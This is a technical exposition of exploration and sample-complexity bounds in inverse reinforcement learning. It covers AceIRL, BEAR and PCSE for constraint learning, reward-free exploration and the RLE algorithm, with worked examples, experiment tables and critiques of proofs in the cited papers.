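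The error-propagation theorem supports the claim that, with high probability, each true feasible reward $r$ has an estimated feasible reward $\hat r$ that satisfies $|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|\le C_h(s,a)$ in every entry. Lindner and colleagues state that this bound holds for any true feasible $r$ and any estimated feasible $\hat r$, which cannot be true. A reward of 0 everywhere and a reward of $R_{\max}$ everywhere both make every policy optimal, so both belong to every feasible set, and they differ by $R_{\max}$ however much data is collected.

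### Adding up uncertainty along a path

An uncertain reward matters more if the learner can easily reach it, and a plan can run into several uncertain rewards in one episode. AceIRL therefore adds up the uncertainties backwards from the last step, just as the Bellman equation adds up rewards. Starting from $E_H(s,a)=0$, it computes

$$E_h(s,a)=\min\!\Big((H-h)R_{\max},\;\;C_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'}E_{h+1}(s',a')\Big).$$

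So $E_h(s,a)$ is the most uncertainty any policy could accumulate after taking $a$ in $s$, according to the estimated dynamics. It is capped because no error in value can exceed the total reward still available.

In the two-path example there are two steps, one for choosing a path and one for collecting whatever lies at its end. Let $R_{\max}=1$. Suppose the learner has taken the safe path 3.6 times as often as the risky one, and one risky attempt in ten has reached the treasure. Uncertainties that fit these visit counts are 0.2 for the safe action, 0.1 for item C, 0.38 for the risky action, 0.6 for item T and 0.2 for the empty field. Then

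$$E_0(\text{safe})=0.2+0.1=0.3,\qquad E_0(\text{risky})=0.38+0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.2=0.62.$$

The treasure has the largest uncertainty of all, but it adds only 0.06 because the learner so rarely gets there.

### The greedy version

In the greedy version, the learner always takes the action with the largest $E_h$. This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with $C_h$ in place of the reward, so any standard planning method can compute the exploration policy. In the example, the learner would take the risky path. The greedy version is nearly the same as reward-free UCRL, an earlier algorithm for exploring an environment without a reward.

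The learner stops when

$$4\max_a E_0(s_0,a)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $s_0$ is the start state. The 4 comes from comparing the policy $\pi^*$, which is optimal for $r$ in the true environment, with the policy $\hat\pi$ that a planner would compute from the estimates. Write $V^\pi(P,r)$ for the value of $\pi$ from the start under dynamics $P$ and reward $r$, and $E$ for the maximum in the stopping rule. For a fixed policy, replacing $P$ with $\hat P$ changes the value by at most $E$, and so does replacing $r$ with its partner $\hat r$. Therefore

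$$\begin{aligned}V^{\pi^*}(P,r)&\le V^{\pi^*}(\hat P,r)+E\le V^{\pi^*}(\hat P,\hat r)+2E\\&\le V^{\hat\pi}(\hat P,\hat r)+2E\le V^{\hat\pi}(\hat P,r)+3E\le V^{\hat\pi}(P,r)+4E.\end{aligned}$$

The middle step adds nothing to the bound, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the estimates. The paper's main text claims that $E$ alone bounds the loss, but the appendix proves only a bound of $4E$, which the stopping rule uses. In the example, this bound is $4\times0.62=2.48$, which guarantees nothing at this point because a two-step episode can earn at most 2.

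The rule is conservative because this argument doesn't account for the errors in $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ cancelling. Under the recall-and-precision criterion, they cancel completely if the learner knows the expert's policy, so the learner may keep exploring long after it has met that criterion. The extra exploration gives it a model of the environment that assigns nearly the right value to every policy under every reward in the allowed range.

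The rule also checks accuracy only at the start state. In the conference version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues required accuracy at every state, action and step, but a small $E_0$ cannot ensure this for states that are hard to reach. Their later version requires accuracy only at the start state.

To see how long the greedy version takes, suppose each batch is one episode. Until the learner stops, $E$ is larger than $\varepsilon/4$. The greedy policy follows the path with the most uncertainty, so the values of $C_h$ along it add up to more than $\varepsilon/8$ per episode on average. (The proof loses a factor of 2 because the learner plans with $\hat P$ but moves according to $P$.) Over $T$ episodes, the total is more than $\varepsilon T/8$ on average.

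But every visit also reduces the uncertainty that remains. Because $C_h$ falls with the square root of the number of visits, the total that a learner can encounter in T episodes is at most of order $H^2R_{\max}\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithms. The total of $\varepsilon T/8$ cannot exceed this for long, so the learner must stop after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^4R_{\max}^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

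In single transitions, the unit that the paper's theorem uses, the bound is $H^5R_{\max}^2SA/\varepsilon^2$.

Uniform sampling with a simulator has a bound of the same order as AceIRL's, which Lindner and colleagues take to mean that a learner can do without a simulator. That is true in the worst case, but the two stopping rules guarantee different things. Uniform sampling makes every entry of the reward accurate, even in states that no policy reaches. AceIRL weights the uncertainty in each state by the probability of reaching it, so it explores hard-to-reach states less and accepts larger errors there.

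### Looking one batch ahead

Recomputing the exploration policy after every episode can take a lot of computation or be impractical, but the greedy version can distribute episodes poorly when batches are larger. Suppose two otherwise identical paths have had 100 and 110 visits, and the next batch has 50 episodes. The greedy policy sends all 50 down the less visited path, so the counts end at 150 and 110. Splitting the batch 30 to 20 would bring both counts to 130, and the larger of the two uncertainties would be lower than under the greedy policy.

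The full version predicts the uncertainty that would remain after a batch with exploration policy $\pi$:

$$\hat C_h(s,a;\pi)=(H-h)R_{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\;2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n_h(s,a)+N_E\,\hat d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}}\right),$$

where $\hat d_h^\pi$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$ under the estimated dynamics. So $N_E\,\hat d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the number of visits that the learner expects to add.

The full version also ignores policies that are clearly bad. After each batch, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm of the user's choice picks one reward $\hat r_k$ from the estimated feasible set. The learner keeps the set $\hat\Pi_k$ of policies whose value under $\hat r_k$ in the estimated environment is within $10\varepsilon_k$ of the best. AceIRL computes the current error bound $\varepsilon_k$ as before, but takes the maximum over only these plausible policies. The bound starts at $H/10$,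 so with $R_{\max}=1$ no policy is excluded at first.

Suppose the estimates make the safe path worth 1 and the risky path worth 0.5. A policy that always takes the risky path loses 0.5 and is no longer plausible once $\varepsilon_k$ falls below 0.05. A policy that takes it one time in ten loses only 0.05, so it remains plausible until $\varepsilon_k$ falls below 0.005. The learner therefore reduces its exploration of the risky path gradually.

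The exploration policy for the next batch solves

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\hat\pi\in\hat\Pi_{k-1}}\;\sum_{h,s,a}\hat d_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\,\hat C_h(s,a;\pi).$$

The learner looks for the exploration policy $\pi$ whose data would leave the least uncertainty along the path of the worst-case plausible policy $\hat\pi$. The policy $\pi$ itself doesn't have to be plausible.

### Why the problem is convex

Lindner and colleagues use four steps to turn the minimum over policies of a maximum over other policies into a single convex problem, which standard software can solve.

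1. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure. A set of nonnegative numbers is a valid occupancy measure if it starts in $s_0$ and if the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the step before. These are linear constraints. The value of a policy under $\hat r_k$ is also linear in its occupancy measure, so membership in the plausible set adds just one more linear constraint.
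2. For a fixed exploration policy, all the predicted uncertainties are fixed numbers. Finding the worst plausible policy then means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which is a linear programme.
3. Every linear programme that maximises has a dual, a linear programme with the same optimal value that minimises instead. In the dual, the predicted uncertainties appear only as lower bounds that the new variables must satisfy.
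4. The learner can now minimise over the exploration policy and the dual variables together. A predicted uncertainty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+N_E d}$, where $d$ is the explorer's occupancy of that pair. This is a convex function of $d$, so the whole problem is convex.

From the solution $d_h(s,a)$, the learner recovers the exploration policy as $\pi_h(a|s)=d_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d_h(s,a')$.

Convexity requires computing the logarithm $\ell$ from the current number of visits instead of the predicted one, and removing the cap on $\hat C_h$. However, the published formula replaces any count below 1 with 1, which breaks convexity for unvisited pairs. Adding 1 to every count instead would avoid this.

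The problem has SAH unknowns for the exploration policy alone (3,280 in the larger of the paper's test environments), and the learner must solve it again after each batch. Lindner and colleagues list an efficient algorithm that avoids this step as a goal for future work.

### What the main theorem promises

For the full version, Theorem 8 in the paper bounds the number of single transitions by the smaller of two terms, up to logarithms:

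$$\min\!\left[\frac{H^5R_{\max}^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},\;\;\frac{H^4R_{\max}^2SA}{\min_{s,a,h}\Delta_h(s,a)^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{\tau-1}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right].$$

The left term is the greedy version's bound. In the right term, the gap $\Delta_h(s,a)$ is the size of the advantage, or how much worse $a$ is than the best action in $s$ at step $h$, under the true feasible reward closest to the one the learner has picked. The error bound one round before the last is $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}$. With small batches, the error bound changes little from round to round, so $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}/\varepsilon$ stays moderate and the number of samples needed depends mainly on the gaps. Ignoring constants, the right term is smaller if every gap exceeds $\varepsilon_{\tau-1}/\sqrt H$.

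Taken literally, however, the gap term is never smaller. The minimum runs over all actions, including the expert's own, whose advantage is zero. Dividing by zero makes the term infinite, and only the greedy bound remains. The same problem appears in the proof, which requires

$$C_h(s,a)\le\Delta_h(s,a)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{48\,\varepsilon_{\tau-1}}$$

at every state, action and step. For the expert's action the right-hand side is zero, and no finite number of visits brings $C_h$ to zero (except by chance of the formula's cap, which is positive at every step that counts).

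Lindner and colleagues describe the advantage as a gap between the best action and the second best, so they evidently mean the minimum over actions that are worse than the best. This reading is sensible because the more clearly the expert's choices beat the alternatives, the sooner the learner can stop studying them. But it does not repair the proof, because the expert's policy is always a plausible policy, and large gaps elsewhere do not reduce the uncertainty along its path.

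The bound for TRAVEL avoids this problem because it takes the smaller of two expressions separately for each state-action pair. If the same were possible for AceIRL, a deterministic expert's actions, one per state and step, would require about $H^5R_{\max}^2S/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, and the gaps would reduce the number needed only for the other actions. The reduction relative to the greedy version could then be at most a factor of about A.

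The proof has two further weak points. To show that the plausible set never excludes a necessary policy, Lindner and colleagues treat the selected reward $\hat r_k$ as close to every true feasible reward, when it is only close to the one it is paired with. They also apply the greedy bound to an exploration policy that looks ahead without showing that it still holds, although its derivation assumed that the learner follows the most uncertain path. The greedy version has neither problem. For the full version, the gap term is more useful as a description of which problems should be easy than as a guarantee.

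The gaps also depend on which reward the user's algorithm picks. If it picks the zero reward, every policy remains plausible, so the full version excludes none.

### A missing factor of S

Even the greedy bound lacks the factor of S that was missing for uniform sampling. Restoring it in the proof of Theorem 8, Zhao and colleagues obtain a cost of order

$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2SA}{\Delta_E\,\varepsilon}$$

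episodes, for rewards between −1 and 1. The additional term on the right applies when the learner sees actions drawn from the expert's policy, and $\Delta_E$ is the smallest probability with which the expert plays any action it uses. For small $\varepsilon$, this term hardly matters. In single transitions, the main term is $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ in Theorem 8.

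A proof can cover all value functions at once by using a finite grid of them, with every possible value function close to some grid point. A value function assigns one number to each of S states, so the size of the grid is exponential in S. The logarithm of this size adds a term proportional to S to $\ell$.

In the earlier example with 10 states and $R_{\max}=1$, values lie between 0 and 10. A grid with 50 levels per state has $50^{10}$ points and comes within 0.1 of every value function. Rounding to this grid adds at most 0.2 to the error, whose target at the first step is 1. The logarithm of the number of points is about 39, which raises the required visits from 25,400 to about 58,000. With thousands of states, this logarithm dominates, and the required visits per pair grow in proportion to S.

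### Experiments

Lindner and colleagues compared both versions with a learner that picks actions at random. They measured how many samples (single transitions) each needed before its policy's normalized regret fell below 0.4. Results are means over 50 random seeds, with standard errors.

The two larger environments have episodes of 20 steps. In Four Paths, the agent starts at the centre of four chains of ten states each, and one chain, chosen at random, has a reward at its end. Each direction has its own probability of failure, between 0 and 0.3, and a failed move takes the agent the opposite way. Double Chain is a line of 31 states with the start in the middle, a reward at one end and a failure probability of 0.1.

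| Environment | Batch size $N_E$ | Random | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 ± 1,886 | 24,180 ± 1,747 | 10,780 ± 1,369 |
| Four Paths | 100 | same | 32,760 ± 2,172 | 14,080 ± 1,603 |
| Four Paths | 200 | same | 52,000 ± 4,057 | 16,160 ± 2,033 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 ± 2,195 | 16,240 ± 842 | 11,580 ± 870 |
| Double Chain | 100 | same | 22,200 ± 1,329 | 15,440 ± 1,031 |
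| Double Chain | 200 | same | 37,200 ± 1,664 | 20,400 ± 1,629 |
| Chain | 1 | 161 ± 8 | 153 ± 8 | 142 ± 9 |
| Gridworld | 1 | 45 ± 2 | 46 ± 3 | 48 ± 2 |
| Random environments | 1 | 22 ± 1 | 23 ± 1 | 21 ± 1 |

With batches of 50 episodes, the full version needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about half as many in Double Chain, and both differences are clear given the standard errors. With batches of 200, the advantage in Four Paths could easily be noise. Larger batches do reduce computation, because the full version needed about eleven batches of 50 in Four Paths but only four of 200.

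In Four Paths, the greedy version did worse than random exploration at every batch size, and at $N_E=200$ it needed more than three times as many episodes as the full version. This is partly because the greedy version commits a whole batch to whatever looked most uncertain beforehand. The cap on $C_h(s,a)$ may also have contributed. With $\delta=0.1$, the printed formula keeps $C_h(s,a)$ at its maximum for about the first 190 visits to a state-action pair at a given step. The greedy version took only about 1,200 episodes, spread over thousands of combinations of state, action and step, so most uncertainties would have looked equally large. The convex problem has no such cap, so the full version can distinguish 5 visits from 50.

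The full version both looks ahead and ignores implausible policies, so the table doesn't show which contributes more to its gain. Lindner and colleagues tested looking ahead separately in Double Chain, with a learner that explores without an expert and receives a reward function afterwards. Looking ahead was significantly better than greedy exploration for larger batches, so it accounts for at least some of the gain.

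AceIRL had no advantage over random exploration in Gridworld and the random environments. These environments have nine states and episodes of ten steps, and every method reached the target within about five episodes. Planning where to explore helps little when random actions reach most states, so these tests provide little evidence about how AceIRL behaves where exploration is difficult.

A simulator still greatly reduced the number of samples needed where states were far from the start. In both Four Paths and Double Chain, uniform sampling with the simulator needed roughly a sixth as many samples as the full version of AceIRL with batches of 50. This is consistent with the theory, because bounds of the same order can have very different constants.

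The comparison doesn't include a learner that copies the expert's recommended actions, so it shows which exploration strategy works best for learning a reward, but not whether learning a reward was the quickest way to the target.

### Learning constraints instead of rewards

The same design works for inverse constrained reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the learner infers an unknown cost function. The expert maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) adapts both versions of AceIRL to discounted problems of this kind without a simulator.

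Their reasoning starts from what the expert gives up. Let $G(s,a)$ be the extra reward that the expert would collect by taking $a$ once in $s$ and then returning to its usual policy. If the expert avoids an action with $G(s,a)>0$, only a constraint can explain it, so the action must lead to a higher cost than the expert's own behaviour. If $G(s,a)\le0$, the expert has no reason to take the action anyway, and the learner infers no constraint. The feasible costs then have a form much like that of the feasible rewards:

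$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,G(s,a)+V^c(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^c(s'),$$

where $\zeta(s,a)$ is a nonnegative weight, $V^c$ is the expert's expected future cost and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Errors in the dynamics now matter in two places, because $G$ also depends on the dynamics. In the two-path example, suppose the learner knows that C is worth 1 and T is worth 5. With $p=0.1$, the risky path is worth 0.5, and the expert avoids it because it is worth less than the safe one. With $p=0.5$, the risky path is worth 2.5, so the expert's safe choice reveals a constraint. The learner has to explore to find out whether there is a constraint. This is hardest near the break-even point of $p=0.2$. If $p$ is 0.21, a hundred attempts give an estimate with a standard error of 0.04, which is too imprecise to show whether $p$ is above 0.2.

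The bounds reflect this difficulty. BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), the counterpart of greedy AceIRL, treats uncertainty about the cost as the reward to collect. Let costs be at most $C_{\max}$, and let $G_{\min}$ be the smallest nonzero size of $G(s,a)$. When $G_{\min}$ is small, the number of samples in the theorem of Yue and colleagues is of order

$$\frac{C_{\max}^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,G_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

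so halving the smallest gap quadruples the cost. The theorem assumes that BEAR stops. But its stopping rule uses the largest uncertainty over all state-action pairs, so one unreachable state is enough to keep it running forever. AceIRL avoids this by weighting each uncertainty by the chance of reaching it.

PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) corresponds to the plausible-policy part of full AceIRL. It explores only with policies that keep the estimated cost close to the budget and earn enough estimated reward, since a constraint can only be detected where there is reward to be gained. Its bound can improve on BEAR's when the cost gaps between actions are large. Like Theorem 8, the bound takes a minimum over all state-action pairs, including the expert's own actions, whose cost advantage is zero, so it needs the same charitable reading. Yue and colleagues also repeat the claim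 that any true and any estimated function lie close together.

In four gridworlds where the environment replaces 5% of actions with random ones, PCSE needed fewer samples to learn than BEAR, random exploration and three other standard strategies. All six strategies ended with similar performance. PCSE also inferred constraints in a maze with continuous positions, which the theory does not cover. In two of the gridworlds, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, however long the learner explored. Some forbidden squares offered no shortcut to the goal, so the expert would have behaved the same way if those squares had been allowed.

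## Can the learner explore first and consider rewards later?

Greedy AceIRL explores without using any reward. It goes where its estimates of the environment are most uncertain, and only afterwards infers which rewards explain the expert's behavior. Researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning call this approach reward-free exploration. Zhao and colleagues build on it with an algorithm that separates exploring from learning about rewards.

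### One dataset for every reward

Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner plays episodes and records where its actions lead, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function, which may be chosen adversarially, and must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one using only the recorded data.

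One dataset can serve every reward because rewards don't affect where actions lead. If the estimated dynamics $\hat P$ give the value of every policy, under every reward, to within $\varepsilon/2$, then the best policy under the estimates is within $\varepsilon$ of the true best, by the same argument as for AceIRL's stopping rule. For any one policy, the error in its value is

$$V^\pi(\hat P,r)-V^\pi(P,r)=\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)\hat V_{h+1}^\pi(s'),$$

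where $\hat V^\pi$ is the policy's value function in the estimated environment. Each state-action pair counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it. Since the planner may end up with any policy, the learner needs data on every pair that some policy can reach with a reasonable probability. It can neglect the others. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no policy reaches a pair more than once in a million episodes, ignorance about that pair changes a value by at most $H$ millionths.

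In the two-path example with $p=0.1$, the 100 walks used to estimate $p$ also give the value of the risky path to within about 0.03, whatever values anyone later assigns to C and T, as long as the treasure is worth at most 1.

### How many episodes this takes

Jin and colleagues explore by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that they reward for reaching one state after another. Kaufmann and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, instead directly reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. Greedy AceIRL closely resembles their algorithm, reward-free UCRL, which adapts a method from 1994.

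*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares its algorithm with these two and with work by Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Ménard and colleagues (2021). It also distinguishes between collecting data that must work for any reward and collecting data that must work only for a limited list of rewards, fixed before the learner collects its data. The rates below are numbers of episodes, for rewards between 0 and 1 and dynamics that may change from step to step. They leave out logarithms and terms that matter only for large $\varepsilon$.

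| Rewards to serve | Algorithm | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Jin and colleagues | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any | Kaufmann and colleagues | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any | Ménard and colleagues | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any | Li and colleagues | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
| A list fixed in advance | Zhang and colleagues | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| A list fixed in advance | Li and colleagues | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ |

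The extra factor of $S$ for arbitrary rewards is the same one that was missing from the bounds of Lindner and colleagues. It arises in both cases because the estimate of $P$ has to work for all value functions at once. No algorithm can improve on $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, even if it knows the reward from the start. So for small enough $\varepsilon$, a learner with a fixed list of possible rewards loses almost nothing by exploring before it sees them.

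### Why this suits the feasible set

The formula for feasible rewards gives a reward for every choice of values $V$ and shortfalls $A$, so a learner that wants to describe the whole set cannot concentrate on the states that matter under one reward. If the learner knows the expert's policy, the only error left in each entry of the reward is the error in the expected value of the next state. Apart from its sign, this is the inner sum in the error formula for reward-free exploration, except that $V$ is a free choice instead of the value of some policy. Data that make the inner sum small for all $V$, along the path of every policy, also make the estimated rewards accurate in the mapping metric. The learner then only has to find out which actions the expert uses.

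### Reward Learning with Exploration

Zhao and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE).

1. In a pilot stage of $NH$ episodes, the learner estimates how often each policy would visit each state-action pair. It does this one step at a time. Once it has estimates for step $h$, it plays $N$ episodes that spread their visits at step $h$ widely, estimates the dynamics there, and uses them to predict the visits at step $h+1$.
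2. From these predictions it computes an exploratory policy $\mu$, which picks one of several deterministic policies at random for each episode.
3. It plays $K$ episodes with $\mu$ and records the next state and the expert's answer at every step.
4. For each pair at each step, it keeps a preset number of the recorded transitions and discards the rest.
5. It estimates the dynamics by counting, and lists the actions that it knows the expert uses.
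6. It returns a rule that takes any $V$ and $A$, puts them into the formula with these estimates, and subtracts a penalty.

The pilot stage and the exploratory policy come from Li and colleagues. Steps 5 and 6 form a standalone algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), which also works on a fixed dataset that someone else collected.

Discarding data in step 4 simplifies the proof. The number of visits to a pair depends on chance events earlier in the same episodes, so the visit counts and the recorded outcomes are not independent. The learner therefore uses the pilot data to compute a number of visits that it will almost certainly exceed, slightly less than a quarter of the number it expects, and keeps only that many transitions. It can then treat them as independent samples.

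### Spreading the visits

The exploratory policy maximises

$$\sum_{h,s,a}\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{KH}+\hat d_h^{\mu}(s,a)\Big).$$

The logarithm increases about as much when the frequency of visits to a pair rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 10% to 20%, so rarely visited pairs get priority. The small constant $1/(KH)$ keeps the logarithm finite for pairs that no policy can reach.

To find $\mu$, Li and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, which improves the mixture one policy at a time. They give each pair a reward of roughly 1 divided by its current frequency, find the policy that collects the most of this reward in the estimated environment, and add some of that policy to the mixture.

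In the two-path example, suppose the mixture takes each path half the time. The safe policy visits two pairs, the safe action and item C, and collects an average of 2 from each, a total of 4. The risky policy collects an average of 2 each from the risky action, the treasure and the empty field, a total of 6. (The treasure is rare, but its reward is correspondingly high.) The method therefore shifts the mixture towards the risky path. Whatever the value of $p$, both policies collect 5 when the risky path's share reaches 60%, and the mixture stops changing.

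Five is also the number of pairs that the learner can reach. In general, the best mixture satisfies

$$\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^\mu(s,a)}\le HSA\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$

leaving aside the small constant and the errors in the pilot's estimates. At the maximum, adding a little more of $\pi$ to the mixture cannot help, so the sum of $(d_h^\pi-d_h^\mu)/d_h^\mu$ is at most zero. Each pair contributes $-1$ to that sum through the second part, and moving those contributions to the other side gives the inequality. The algorithm settles for a sum of at most $2HSA$, which it reaches after a number of rounds of order $HSA\log(KH)$.

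This inequality leads almost directly to the sample complexity. After $K$ episodes, the learner has about $K d_h^\mu(s,a)$ observations of a pair, so its error about the expected value of the next state is of order $H/\sqrt{K d_h^\mu(s,a)}$. Adding up these errors along the path of any policy $\pi$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\pi\,\frac{H}{\sqrt{K d_h^\mu}}\;\le\;\frac{H}{\sqrt K}\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a} d_h^\pi}\,\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi}{d_h^\mu}}\;\le\;\frac{H}{\sqrt K}\sqrt{H}\sqrt{HSA}=\sqrt{\frac{H^4SA}{K}} .$$

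To bring this below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for one choice of $V$. Covering many choices multiplies the number by $\log\mathcal N$, where $\mathcal N$ is the size of a grid that comes close to every $V$ of interest. Zhao and colleagues thus prove that, for very small $\varepsilon$, RLE needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^4SA\,\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H^2SA}{\Delta\,\varepsilon},$$

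where $\Delta$ is the smallest probability with which the expert plays any action it uses.

If all possible $V$ are included, $\log\mathcal N$ is of order $S$ up to a logarithm, and the main term becomes $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. This matches the corrected bound for AceIRL, but RLE's guarantee holds in the mapping metric. If the user only wants rewards for a fixed list of choices, $\log\mathcal N$ is at most the logarithm of the list's length, which is about 14 for a million choices.

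The bound has one more factor of $H$ than the best rate for reward-free exploration. When $V$ is the value function of the policy, the variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$ if each reward is at most 1. An arbitrary $V$ need not satisfy this relation, so each of the $H$ steps can contribute up to $H^2$, for a total of $H^3$.

### The penalty

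After $n$ observations of a pair, the penalty for a given $V$ is

$$b_h(s,a)=c\,\min\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(V_{h+1})}{n}}+\frac{HL}{n}+\frac{\varepsilon}{H}\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac Ln}\Big),\;H\right).$$

Here $L$ is $\log\mathcal N$ times $\log(HSA/\delta)$, $c$ is a constant that Zhao and colleagues don't specify, and the variance measures how much $V$ differs between the possible next states. The term with $\varepsilon/H$ accounts for rounding $V$ to a grid. If all the possible next states have the same value, the variance is zero and the learner has less need to know where the action leads. AceIRL's uncertainty $C_h$ doesn't include this variance and always uses the widest possible spread instead.

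Suppose that the treasure is worth 1, the field is worth 0 and the estimate of $p$ is 0.1, so the variance is 0.09. With $L=20$ and $n=100$, the first two terms are 0.13 and 0.40, even before the learner multiplies them by $c$. The risky path is worth only 0.1, so a planner would avoid it unless the safe path was worth very little. After 10,000 walks, the two terms total less than 0.02.

To keep the estimated reward from exceeding the true one, the penalty only has to cover the error in the dynamics. If the learner has not yet noticed that the expert uses some action, it treats the action as one that the expert avoids and subtracts the shortfall $A_h(s,a)$. This makes the estimated reward less accurate, but never too high. The learner cannot make the opposite mistake, because it lists an action only after the expert has played or approved it. (The paper's main text claims that the penalty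 covers errors about the expert too. The formula doesn't ensure this, but the proof in the appendix doesn't need it.)

### What the learner asks the expert

RLE works with either kind of answer from the expert. If the expert says yes or no to the learner's own action, one visit to the state-action pair is enough to learn whether the expert would take that action. If the expert instead names actions drawn from its policy, the learner may need repeated visits before a rare action appears.

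If the expert uses an action with probability $\Delta$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ answers is $(1-\Delta)^n$. To have a 99% chance of seeing it, the learner needs 7 answers for $\Delta=0.5$, 459 for $\Delta=0.01$ and about 4.6 million for $\Delta=10^{-6}$. The analysis must therefore assume a minimum probability, and the bound contains the term $H^2SA/(\Delta\varepsilon)$. Yes-or-no answers remove both the assumption and the term. Even when the expert names actions instead, the term rarely dominates. For $H=5$, $S=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it exceeds the main term only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.0004.

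On a fixed dataset, the cost depends on how well the data cover the policy $\pi$ for which the user wants accurate values. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a coefficient

$$C^\star=\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^{\mathrm{data}}(s,a)},$$

and RLP needs on the order of $H^4SC^\star\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Putting the exploratory policy's $HSA$ into this formula gives $C^\star=A$, which reproduces the main term for RLE. With data from a deterministic expert and accuracy required only along the expert's own path, $C^\star=1$. If rewards are also at most 1, the cost falls to $H^3S\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$.

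By these bounds, exploring for all policies takes about $HA$ times as many episodes as watching the expert, or 20 times as many with $H=5$ and $A=4$. But the learner can't find out where the risky path leads by watching the expert, however many episodes it watches.

### A limit for every algorithm

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no online algorithm can achieve the same accuracy in the mapping metric for all $V$ and $A$ with fewer than about

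$$\frac{H^3SA\,\min(S,A)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes in the worst case. They construct environments in which the learner can wait in the start state for as long as it likes and then choose one of $\min(S,A)$ rooms. In the room it takes one of $A$ actions and lands in one of $S$ final states, where it remains. Each action makes half of the final states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. Which half it favours is secret, and differs for every combination of step, room and action.

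The environment therefore contains about $H\cdot\min(S,A)\cdot A$ secret patterns, and each episode gives one observation of one pattern. A final state can be worth up to $H$, so to keep the error at most $\varepsilon$, the learner must detect relative changes in probability of order $\varepsilon/H$. Each observation provides about $(\varepsilon/H)^2$ bits of information, and a pattern contains on the order of $S$ bits, so each pattern takes about $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations. Multiplying by the number of patterns gives the bound.

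Changing a pattern also changes which rewards are feasible. A reward that makes some action exactly as good as the expert's choice under one pattern can make that action better than the expert's choice under another. So the difficulty goes beyond the relabelling that the mapping metric sometimes counts as an error.

The upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of $HS/\min(S,A)$. This is $H$ if there are at least as many actions as states, and $HS/A$ otherwise. With $H=5$, $S=10$ and $A=4$, the factor is 12.5, but in an environment as large as Four Paths, with 20 steps, 41 states and 4 actions, it is 205. The $\min(S,A)$ appears because the learner needs a separate action for each room. Zhao and colleagues attribute the similar factor in their bound for fixed datasets to technicalities of the construction and leave open whether it could be $S$ instead.

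### Far from practice

The theorem for RLE assumes that

$$\varepsilon\le H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}.$$

For $H=5$, $S=10$ and $A=4$, this is about $1.25\times10^{-16}$, which is smaller than the gap between 1 and the next double-precision number. At that accuracy, the main term is $1.6\times10^{37}$ episodes.

The condition is much stricter than the proof requires. It is meant to ensure that the pilot stage, in which $N$ is of order $\sqrt{H^9S^7A^7K}$, takes fewer episodes than the main stage. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is already true once $K$ reaches $H^{11}(SA)^7$, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about $1.8\times10^{-7}$ in the example. That is still $8\times10^{18}$ episodes, which would take about 250,000 years at a million episodes per second.

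A less ambitious target doesn't help much. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the main term is only 25 million episodes, but the proof also requires $N\le KH$, so $K$ must be at least $H^7(SA)^7$, or about $10^{16}$. This minimum is so large mainly because the pilot stage treats an action's outcome as completely unknown until the number of observations exceeds $H^3S^3A^3$ (8 million here) multiplied by a logarithm and an unspecified constant.

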